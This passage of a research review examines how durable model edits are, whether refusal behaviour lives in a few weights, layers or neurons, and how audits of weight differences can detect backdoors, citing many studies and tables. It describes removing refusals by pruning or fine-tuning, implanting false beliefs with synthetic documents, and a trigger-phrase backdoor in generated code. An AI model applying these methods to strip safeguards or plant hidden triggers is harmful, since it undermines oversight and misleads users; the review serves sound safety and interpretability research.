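An edit can work at first and fail later. To test how durable an edit is, researchers change a fact, then fine-tune the model on unrelated data, rephrase the question or put other text before it. They count how often the new answer survives. Some also run the same test on facts from pretraining. Edited facts, which sit in one or a few layers, are often more fragile than the original ones. Some researchers infer from this that the original facts are spread over many layers.

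### Edits after further fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 original ones in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. They used only facts that the model knew with some confidence. They tested three editing methods, which were ROME, fine-tuning one MLP matrix, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight change. Every edit worked at first. Wen and Zhang then fine-tuned the models on other data, after removing texts that shared key words with the facts. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after instruction tuning.

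| Editing method | Layers edited, of 32 | Edited facts kept | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6 | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one matrix | 1 | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 27 to 32 | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Although the result for MALMEN is a tie, fine-tuning lowered the score for the edited facts more than for the original ones. Wen and Zhang point out that editing had already reduced the original facts from 100% to about 80%, while the edited facts were still at 100% when fine-tuning began.

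Durability also depended on the later training data. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived worse than the other two methods' edits after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but survived best after training on other facts written in the same short format as the edits.

ROME's edits did not last as well as the original facts, even though the model gave the edited answers higher probabilities. The new answers had an average probability above 99% after editing, compared with about 60% for original facts. In one example, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 26% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and ROME changed the answer to "Apple", at 99%. After two passes through the web text, the model's top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

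*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The editing methods included MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which restricts the weight change to directions that barely affect existing facts. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

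| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA, which is true on average. But in GPT-J, full fine-tuning removed almost none, while LoRA removed about 15%. A team that tested durability only with adapters could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many edits survive full fine-tuning.

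### Which layers the later training changes

Wen and Zhang base their case for distributed storage mainly on a second experiment. They edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only five neighbouring layers at a time. The model retained edited facts least well when those layers were centred on layer 10, and better when they were further away. It retained original facts about equally well wherever the fine-tuned layers were. When they instead edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, the model retained edited and original facts equally well. Wen and Zhang suggest that an edited fact is concentrated in one layer, whereas an original fact is probably distributed across several.

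The flat result for original facts has another explanation, because it is an average over 100 facts. Suppose each original fact sits in a single layer, with the facts spread evenly over the 48 layers, and fine-tuning a layer erases 60% of the facts in it. Any five layers then hold about 10% of the original facts, so retention falls by about 6 points whichever five the researcher trains. The edited facts all sit in layer 10, so their retention falls by 60 points when training includes that layer and doesn't fall otherwise. This would produce the same contrast even if no original fact were spread across layers. Following each original fact separately would help test this, since a fact stored in one layer should be vulnerable only when training includes that layer.

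Cheng and colleagues found that leaving the edited layers alone did not protect the edits. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning only the edited layers reduced edit success from 100% to 57.8%, and fine-tuning only the other layers reduced it to 60.3%. It is therefore risky to conclude that a fact is stored in certain layers because training those layers erases it. The other layers supply the edited layers' input and turn their output into an answer, so changing them can break an edit without changing the weights that hold it.

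They also report that more edits survived when all the layers were fine-tuned, with 90.55% still working. They attribute this to each layer changing more when fewer layers are trained. The 90.55% figure is doubtful, because their main results give 49% to 57% for Llama 2 with the same editing method, dataset and number of edits, and give exactly 90.55% for GPT-2 XL. If the main results are right, the difference they are explaining does not exist.

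The same study compared activations before and after each kind of training. Edits changed activations mainly from the edited layer onward, while fine-tuning caused larger changes across more layers, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Cheng and colleagues argue that these broad changes overwhelm the small, local ones from editing. That may explain why edits fade, but the layer where an edit's effect starts isn't evidence of where knowledge is stored, because on the same prompt the layers below the edit have the same inputs and weights as before, so their activations can't change.

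### When the old answer comes back

Fine-tuning often replaces an edited answer with a related wrong one, such as Intel, but changing the prompt can bring back the original. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but returns to Biden if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president.

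Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of prefix: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. With the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55.0% after ROME and 35.2% after MEND, a forerunner of MALMEN. With the question, the figure for AlphaEdit was 34.5%. They built the test set from cases where the old answer had already returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these are not failure rates for edits in general. They did not use AlphaEdit to select the cases, so its high figure at least shows that the problem extends to a newer method.

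To find the mechanism, they patched last-token activations from a run with the prefix into a run without it. Patching later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. Switching off selected later attention layers removed the reversal. Switching off only the heads that promoted the old answer had a partial effect. In Llama 3 8B after ROME edits, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%.

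These heads might be retrieving the original fact from the weights, or they might be copying a name from the prompt, since the prefixes discuss the old answer by name. Testing a prefix that names a different wrong answer would help distinguish these explanations.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, provide evidence that copying is only part of the explanation. They built prefixes around words that the Wikidata database links to an answer, excluding the answer itself. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one prefix mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation. MEMIT edits succeeded 90.9% of the time without a prefix. Prefixes with uncommon words linked to the old answer lowered this to 72.7%, compared with 88.0% for words linked to the new answer, so the old association evidently survived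 the edit.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered old answers by training a single mask that sets the same positions to zero in every edited weight matrix. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer for 82% of edits not used to train the mask, up from 0.2% without the mask. The mask could not have learned those facts, so the model must still have contained them. Wen and Zhang had concluded that ROME erases old knowledge, because the original answers rarely returned during fine-tuning. The mask result is better evidence, since there is no particular reason to expect unrelated training to restore an old answer.

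Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit writes a strong signal that later attention layers weight too heavily, which suppresses the original fact without overwriting it. This would explain how a change to one layer can override a fact stored in many, but it doesn't show that the fact is stored that way. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the original weights, so the old association could survive in the edited matrix itself and reappear once the mask disrupts the addition.

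### Do edits rely on shortcuts?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticize editing more broadly in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, comparing it to an adversarial attack, which looks for the smallest change that forces a chosen output. An edit found this way may link a name to a new answer without the model learning what the sentence means.

They tested nine methods, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. They then asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the ordinary one. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after MEMIT edits on two of the datasets.

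| Wording in the edit | Wording in the test | Multi-CounterFact | Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | is | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| is | is not | 69.4% | 6.2% |
| is not | is not | 97.8% | 73.7% |
| is not | is | 81.5% | 43.6% |

On Multi-CounterFact, the word "not" made little difference. Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. After an ordinary edit on Wiki-CounterFact, MEMIT produced the new answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts, and the other methods had similar rates.

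The way these methods work explains part of the failure. They edit the model's processing of the subject's last token, here "Darrieux". Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the "is" or "is not" that follows cannot affect this processing, and the edit adds the same signal in both cases. Only the processing of later tokens can take the negation into account. The main experiments also lack an important control, which is to test the unedited model on negated prompts about its original facts. If it completes "is not" with "French", the problem is partly how the model handles negation.

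The second test avoids negation by having the model label a statement of the new fact as true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for 93.4% of prompts but classified only 37.3% of the statements correctly. This is stronger evidence that the edit changed a particular completion more than what the model treats as true. But the test measures how widely the model uses the new fact, and a widely used fact could still be stored in one layer.

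### Fragile storage or weak editing?

If storing a fact in a few layers makes it fragile, edits of similar size and location should be about equally fragile. Wen and Zhang's results don't fit this well. ROME and their fine-tuning method each changed one MLP matrix in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, but 37% of ROME's edits survived, compared with 63% of the fine-tuning edits. MALMEN changed only the last six layers, and 82% of its edits survived. Editing later layers may partly explain MALMEN's higher survival rate. Using all three methods on the same late layers would separate the effect of the method from that of the layer.

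Wen and Zhang also suggest an explanation unrelated to layers: a model meets an original fact in many wordings during pretraining, whereas an edit often uses just one. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) supports this. Models trained to predict a passage word by word had trouble recalling facts from later in the passage, but recall almost recovered when the question followed the original preceding text. Park and colleagues made MEMIT-style edits more robust by varying the text before the fact during editing and penalising differences between the resulting activations. In both studies, fragility depended on how the model learned the fact.

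In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple flaw in training had made fine-tuning look like a poor editing method. Earlier studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next. When the model was trained this way on 1,000 facts in five groups, only 51% of the edits in the first group still worked at the end, compared with 96% in the last group. Going through all the facts repeatedly raised every group to at least 97%, with no change in which weights were trained. The improvement is good evidence that forgetting can come from the training procedure, but because the repeated passes also refreshed the earlier facts, it does not show that the edits would survive later training on something else.

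Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned 160 locations in Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and nearly all could learn the new facts. But as with ROME, a location that can hold a new fact may not have held the original one. Self-repair after ablation is more direct evidence that the original computation is partly redundant.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *Believe It or Not*, that implanted facts need not be shallow. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training a LoRA adapter on 40,000 varied synthetic documents about each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used such facts when it wrote code or estimated costs. It usually defended them through four rounds of debate, and even when told that its training had included something false. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements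 mostly classified the implanted claims as true. AlphaEdit, a localized editing method, did poorly throughout.

Implanted facts that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were less robust. In a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter model, new probes could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. These tests challenged the facts with prompts and probes, but not with further fine-tuning.

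Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the facts generalised so well. AlphaEdit differs from their method in both its training data and the weights it changes, so comparing the two methods can't establish which difference matters more for durability. A useful next experiment would be to train two models on the same documents, one with an adapter on a single layer and the other with adapters on every layer, and then fine-tune both on unrelated data. If the facts lasted just as long in the single-layer model, the fragility of ROME edits would be weak evidence about how many layers an original fact occupies.

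## Is safety behaviour confined to a few layers or neurons?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can weaken these refusals, even unintentionally. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) reviews the early evidence. In late 2023, researchers reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse less. Others found that training on harmful data had the same effect, even when they updated only a LoRA adapter.

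The review tentatively suggests that so little training does so much damage because refusals might depend on a small, easily disturbed part of the network. It also describes the related idea that safety training adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has, and that later training can undo this wrapper.

However, fragility is weak evidence for a small safety region. Suppose a model refuses when the contributions of 1,000 neurons add up to more than 0.95, and each neuron contributes 0.001. The total is 1, so the model refuses. If fine-tuning shrinks every contribution by 6%, the total falls to 0.94 and the model stops refusing, even though every neuron contributes equally.

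### Weights that matter mainly for safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made the best-known early case for a small safety region. They studied Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and gave every weight two importance scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for following ordinary instructions. Each score is the weight multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They looked for weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

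Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way made the 7-billion-parameter model stop refusing almost all of 100 harmful test requests. A second method identified output directions that mattered for refusals and were perpendicular to those that mattered for ordinary answers. It needed fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, or about 2.5%.

Wei and colleagues call the selected weights "neurons", but each is a single entry in a weight matrix. In a model with seven billion parameters, 3% is about 200 million entries. They ranked the weights separately within each row of each matrix, which tends to spread the selection over the whole network. Their result therefore suggests that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, but not that these weights sit in a few layers.

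Separating safety from general ability was essential. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those needed for ordinary instructions, reduced average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, below the roughly 0.38 expected from random guessing. The more selective removal kept accuracy above 0.5, but the model could still have lost up to two fifths of its advantage over guessing. The direction-based method preserved general ability better. In one case, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the model stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests under normal use.

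Probing would not have identified these weights. Probes on more than half of the 1,024 attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but removing the most accurate heads weakened refusals less than removing the selected weights did, for the same loss of general ability.

### Freezing the critical weights

If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the critical weights, freezing those weights should prevent the loss. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

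| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when the model was trained very little. After training on 100 examples, the model lost most of its refusals even though two thirds of its weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

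This result rules out a simple defence, but it doesn't show that the frozen weights were unimportant in the original model. Training the other weights can stop the frozen ones from having their usual effect, just as training only the unedited layers broke edited facts. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether the small benefit after 10 examples came from choosing the right weights to freeze or just from training fewer weights.

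Other studies of freezing report conflicting results. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identified a set of safety layers and found that freezing them did preserve refusals, while a study of multilingual models found that freezing safety-related parameters was not enough. A successful freeze is useful as a defence, but it is ambiguous evidence about where safety behaviour is located, because freezing whole layers limits how much the model can change in any respect.

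### Copying weights from a safer model

Removing or freezing weights tests which ones a model needs to stay safe. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, instead tested which weights could transfer refusals to another model. They used two pairs of models. In each pair, the models had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

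The first pair uses a 28-layer Qwen architecture, and the second uses a 32-layer Llama architecture. Each test used 30 requests that the safer model refused and the other model answered. The table shows the number of refusals on the request sets TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
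| MLPs, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| MLPs, layers 8 to 11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Attention and MLPs, first half of layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Attention and MLPs, second half of layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

MLPs transferred far more refusals than attention did. In a larger test of the Qwen pair with 100 requests, MLPs transferred 61 refusals and attention transferred 8. But MLPs also have about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen architecture and four times as many in the Llama one. Relative to its size, attention did at least as well as the MLPs on two of the three Qwen tests. The comparison shows that MLPs carry more of the transferable behaviour, but not that refusals are especially concentrated in them.

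To narrow down the location, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. They started with the unsafe model, added whichever block restored the most refusals, and repeated this until they had added every block. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six combinations of model pair and test set. They describe this as a consistent concentration in the middle of the network.

The evidence for these layers is weaker than winning six out of six searches suggests. In four searches, the block beat the next best block by one request out of 30. In the SGXSTest search for the Qwen pair, it tied with four other blocks at three refusals, and for the Llama pair every block scored zero. The researchers broke ties by counting other acceptable answers, such as harmless replies that were not explicit refusals. In the 100-request test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the next best block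 produced 11.

Larger transfers also don't support the idea that safety behaviour has a single location. In the Qwen pair's 100-request test, transferring the second half of the network restored 44 refusals and transferring the first half restored 24, although layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, nearly all the effect came from the first half. Testing only one pair could have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

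The parts also interact, which scoring blocks one at a time can't reveal. The safer Llama model refused all 30 SGXSTest requests, but the hybrid with all its MLPs refused only four, and the one with all its attention weights refused none. In the Qwen pair, copying six of the seven MLP blocks gave 24 refusals on TwinPrompt, but adding the seventh reduced this to 19.

The MLPs also transferred unwanted refusals. In the larger test, the hybrid with all the MLPs refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid. Using only layers 8 to 11 led to just one refusal of a harmless request, but it also transferred few of the useful refusals.

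### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether safety has its own directions in the weights, even if those directions run through many layers. For Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. They then used the singular vectors of this difference to identify the main directions in which alignment had changed each matrix's outputs.

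If the columns of U are the k strongest of these directions, they can split any later update ΔW into two parts:

part inside the subspace = UUᵀΔW

part outside the subspace = (I − UUᵀ)ΔW

For example, if U contains only the first coordinate axis, the inside part keeps the first row of ΔW and sets the others to zero.

They then fully fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and added only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace back to the aligned model. If the subspace were specific to safety, this part should preserve much of the harmful change but little of the improvement in mathematics. The table shows results for two models when the subspace contained a quarter of the possible directions. A judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

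| Model and measure | Aligned model | After fine-tuning | Strongest quarter of alignment directions | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In the Qwen model, the alignment directions preserved 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the increase in harmfulness. Random directions preserved about a fifth of each. The alignment directions therefore affected the model more than random ones did, but they affected mathematics and harmful behaviour to a similar degree. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning.

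The Llama 2 results are less clear. The alignment directions again preserved similar shares, 40% for mathematics and 36% for harmfulness, but random directions preserved 30% and 10%, so harmfulness depended more on the choice of directions than mathematics did. This might reflect a partial concentration of safety, though the mathematics scores differ by only one point. It is still far from a separate safety subspace, because the same directions also preserved much of the mathematics.

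In a second, reverse test, the researchers trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions to try to remove the harm. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing alignment directions lowered mathematics scores faster than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

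Both projection tests depend on having the right candidate subspace, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

An overlap of 0 means the subspaces are perpendicular, and 1 means the smaller lies entirely within the larger. For example, if two 10-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space share four directions and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap is 0.4. Two random subspaces of that size have an expected overlap of 0.1.

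Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so a dedicated safety subspace, if one exists, should appear in both updates. All the overlaps between updates were above chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning was not the largest at any layer of any model. With the standard aligned models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates. In models the researchers had trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

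The high overlap between mathematics and harmful updates may be partly because both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the developers' alignment training started from the base model and used a different procedure. Comparing two harmless updates on unrelated subjects would show how much overlap the shared starting point produces.

These findings partly agree with those of Wei and colleagues, who also found that the strongest safety directions were needed for general ability. Removing just one of these directions per matrix reduced accuracy to 0.38. Wei and colleagues isolated safety only after excluding directions that mattered for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues did not exclude such directions from their candidate subspaces, so their projection tests do not rule out a smaller safety subspace found that way.

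The same study also compared activations and found that harmful prompts sometimes shared more of their main activation directions with mathematics prompts than with another set of harmful prompts. Earlier work, which the study cites, found that removing a single direction from the residual stream prevents refusals and that adding it causes them. Both results can be true, because a direction that carries 0.1% of the squared activation could control refusals while hardly affecting a comparison of the directions with the most activity.

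### Where recent studies place safety neurons

Three 2026 studies point to different depths.

| Study | Models | How it chooses a location | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Two pairs of text models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Copies weights and counts restored refusals | MLPs, especially layers 8 to 11 of 28 or 32 |
| *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | Ten models that process text and images, 2 to 32 billion parameters | Replaces a neuron's activation with its average on safe requests | Mainly MLP gates in the middle layers |
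| *Perturbation Probing* | 13 models from four families | Combines a neuron's direct effect on refusal words with its response to a changed prompt | MLP neurons in late layers |

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used probes to find neurons whose activity differed between requests the model refused and safe requests it answered. They then set each candidate's activation to its average on safe requests and measured how much less likely the model became to begin a refusal. They kept only the neurons whose effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons. Most of these were in the MLP gates, which control how strongly other MLP signals pass through.

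In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) measured how strongly each MLP neuron's output vector favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. They multiplied this by how much the neuron's activation changed when they altered the prompt.

This method may favour late layers because it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output words. A neuron in layer 8 that triggers a refusal through layer 20 could have no direct effect. If similar searches for neurons involved in refusal, recalling capital cities and grammar all led to late layers, that result would be better explained by the search method than by anything specific to safety.

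The words chosen to represent refusal also affect which neurons are selected. When Liu and colleagues used an entirely different word, only 30% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. Removing the selected neurons reduced the preference for refusal words by 61% in a Qwen model but had no effect in a Gemma model. Using their own method, Li and colleagues found 123 safety neurons in Gemma 4 31B, and suppressing them lowered refusals of direct harmful requests by 27 percentage points. A method may therefore fail to find safety neurons in a model that has them.

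Attention can't be excluded either. Liu and colleagues cite work on Llama 2 in which removing one attention head raised the share of successful harmful requests from 4% to 64%. This is consistent with their own findings about MLPs, because a head could detect or pass on a signal that MLP neurons later turn into a refusal.

### Neurons found in later rounds

The earlier work on self-repair suggests that one search can miss neurons whose role becomes visible only after others stop working. Li and colleagues therefore ran their search three times, holding the neurons found in earlier rounds at their average values on safe requests.

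Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. In the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B, they found 50, 55 and 25, so the second round found more than the first. The third round still found 30 new neurons in Gemma 4 31B, so even the final totals are probably too low.

Li and colleagues call the neurons found in later rounds backup neurons, but their method doesn't show that all of them were inactive before the first group was suppressed. Probing produced roughly 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and each round tested interventions on only the top 500. Some neurons found in the second round may not have been tested in the first. Measuring each later neuron's effect in the intact model and again after suppressing the first group would distinguish backup neurons from those the first round missed.

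The total was still small, averaging 88 neurons per model, or less than 0.01%. Their importance varied widely between models. When the researchers suppressed them, refusals of direct harmful requests fell from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model's refusals seem to rely heavily on a few neurons. The search found about twice as many neurons in the larger model (100, compared with 48), but that model still refused most of the requests when they were suppressed.

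The result also applied only to harmful text. When the question was neutral and the harm was in an image, the search found between zero and nine neurons per model, and suppressing them had little consistent effect on new images. Li and colleagues conclude that safety is localized for text but spread out for images. To support this, they removed directions from the activations. The effect on text refusals levelled off after about five directions, while the effect for images kept growing up to 50. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the text effect levelled off at just 5 to 7 percentage points, so those directions accounted for little of the model's refusal behaviour.

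### Refusing in different words

Liu and colleagues conclude that some supposed safety neurons control the template a model uses to refuse, not whether it refuses. When they removed about 50 such neurons, the format of the response changed for 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model gave harmful help in only three cases, all with disclaimers.

Their search measured whether the model preferred words that usually begin a refusal. In intact models, this preference predicted the response to 94% to 100% of harmful prompts. But the measure can fail after an intervention that changes the model's usual wording.

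Li and colleagues checked for this problem by scoring refusals both with a list of standard phrases and with a judge model that read the whole answer. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell on 200 requests from a separate test set.

| Model | Fall by standard phrases | Fall by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 7.5 |
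| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 | 2.0 |

By the phrase count, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma lost about as many refusals as the other two models, but by the judge's ratings they mostly still refused. On another set of requests, the two measures almost agreed for Gemma but differed even more for Qwen3.5-9B, so the same neurons can mainly affect the wording on some requests and the decision to refuse on others.

The older results from Wei and colleagues have the same weakness. The team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, but some of those answers may have been unusual refusals or incoherent text. Zong and colleagues avoided this problem by reading every answer themselves.

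### Toxic neurons and preference training

Researchers have also tested localization on toxic language. An earlier study had concluded that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, reduces toxicity by dampening a few "toxic neurons" in the MLP layers. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the reduction these neurons explain.

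They trained a probe on the final layer to detect toxic text and selected the 256 MLP neurons whose output vectors best matched the probe's direction. They then set these neurons in the original model to their average activations from the DPO-trained model, leaving everything else unchanged. If the earlier explanation were complete, this should have reproduced most of DPO's benefit. The scores below are average toxicity ratings from 0 to 1.

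| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction. A smaller set of neurons, chosen because their output vectors matched toxic words, accounted for between 0.4% and 20%. The earlier study had used GPT-2 Medium, where toxic neurons mattered most, so its explanation would have seemed more complete than it was for the other three models.

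Yang and colleagues found that DPO changed activations slightly across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the output away from the toxic direction, and most of the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a small net reduction. They divided the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether each neuron's output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its original activation was positive or negative. The earlier explanation covered only the group with toxic output vectors and positive activations.

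Changing all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. This is good evidence that DPO's effect is distributed. But the four groups include only neurons whose changes helped, while DPO also changed neurons in the opposite direction, so it isn't surprising that the groups could outperform it. The experiment also doesn't show that every helpful neuron is necessary. A much smaller set might work nearly as well if the neurons were chosen by how much DPO changed their contribution instead of by how toxic their output vectors look.

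## What do audits miss when they read only adapters or selected weights?

An audit for hidden behaviour looks for things a model does that its supplier hasn't disclosed or its users wouldn't expect. The auditor usually starts without knowing what the behaviour is. Backdoors are especially hard to find because they appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase, so an auditor who tests only ordinary prompts may never see one.

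Weight differences are useful to audit because they don't depend on the prompt. Suppose fine-tuning adds the rank-one matrix baᵀ to a weight matrix. For an input x, the output changes by (aᵀx)b. If only a trigger phrase produces activity along a, then aᵀx is zero for every ordinary prompt, and no number of ordinary tests would reveal the change. But an auditor who has the original weights can subtract them and recover b, the direction in which the trigger shifts the output, without guessing the trigger or running an untrusted model.

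The auditor still has to look in the right matrix and work out what b means. Current methods read only some of the matrices, or only the strongest directions in each, and researchers have tested some of these methods only on LoRA adapters.

### A one-page summary of the weights

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the code contact a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and produced a one-page summary, without running either model. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, received this summary, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change, and estimated the probability that the fine-tuning had done anything else relevant to security.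 Bulut counted an estimate above 50% as a flag.

The page has two tables. The directions table covers every layer, but only the matrices that write to the residual stream. For each of these, the script finds the 16 strongest singular directions of the weight difference and the tokens that best match them. The MLP table covers only the last layer's MLP, but reflects the whole change to it. The script feeds the embeddings of 115 tokens from the example answers to this MLP, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. For one backdoored model, "invalid" topped the row for "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

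Bulut also gave the same reviewer a summary of output changes. A script produced the summary by running both models on the six example tasks and their correct answers, without the trigger, and listing tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely.

| Models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
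| Backdoored, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

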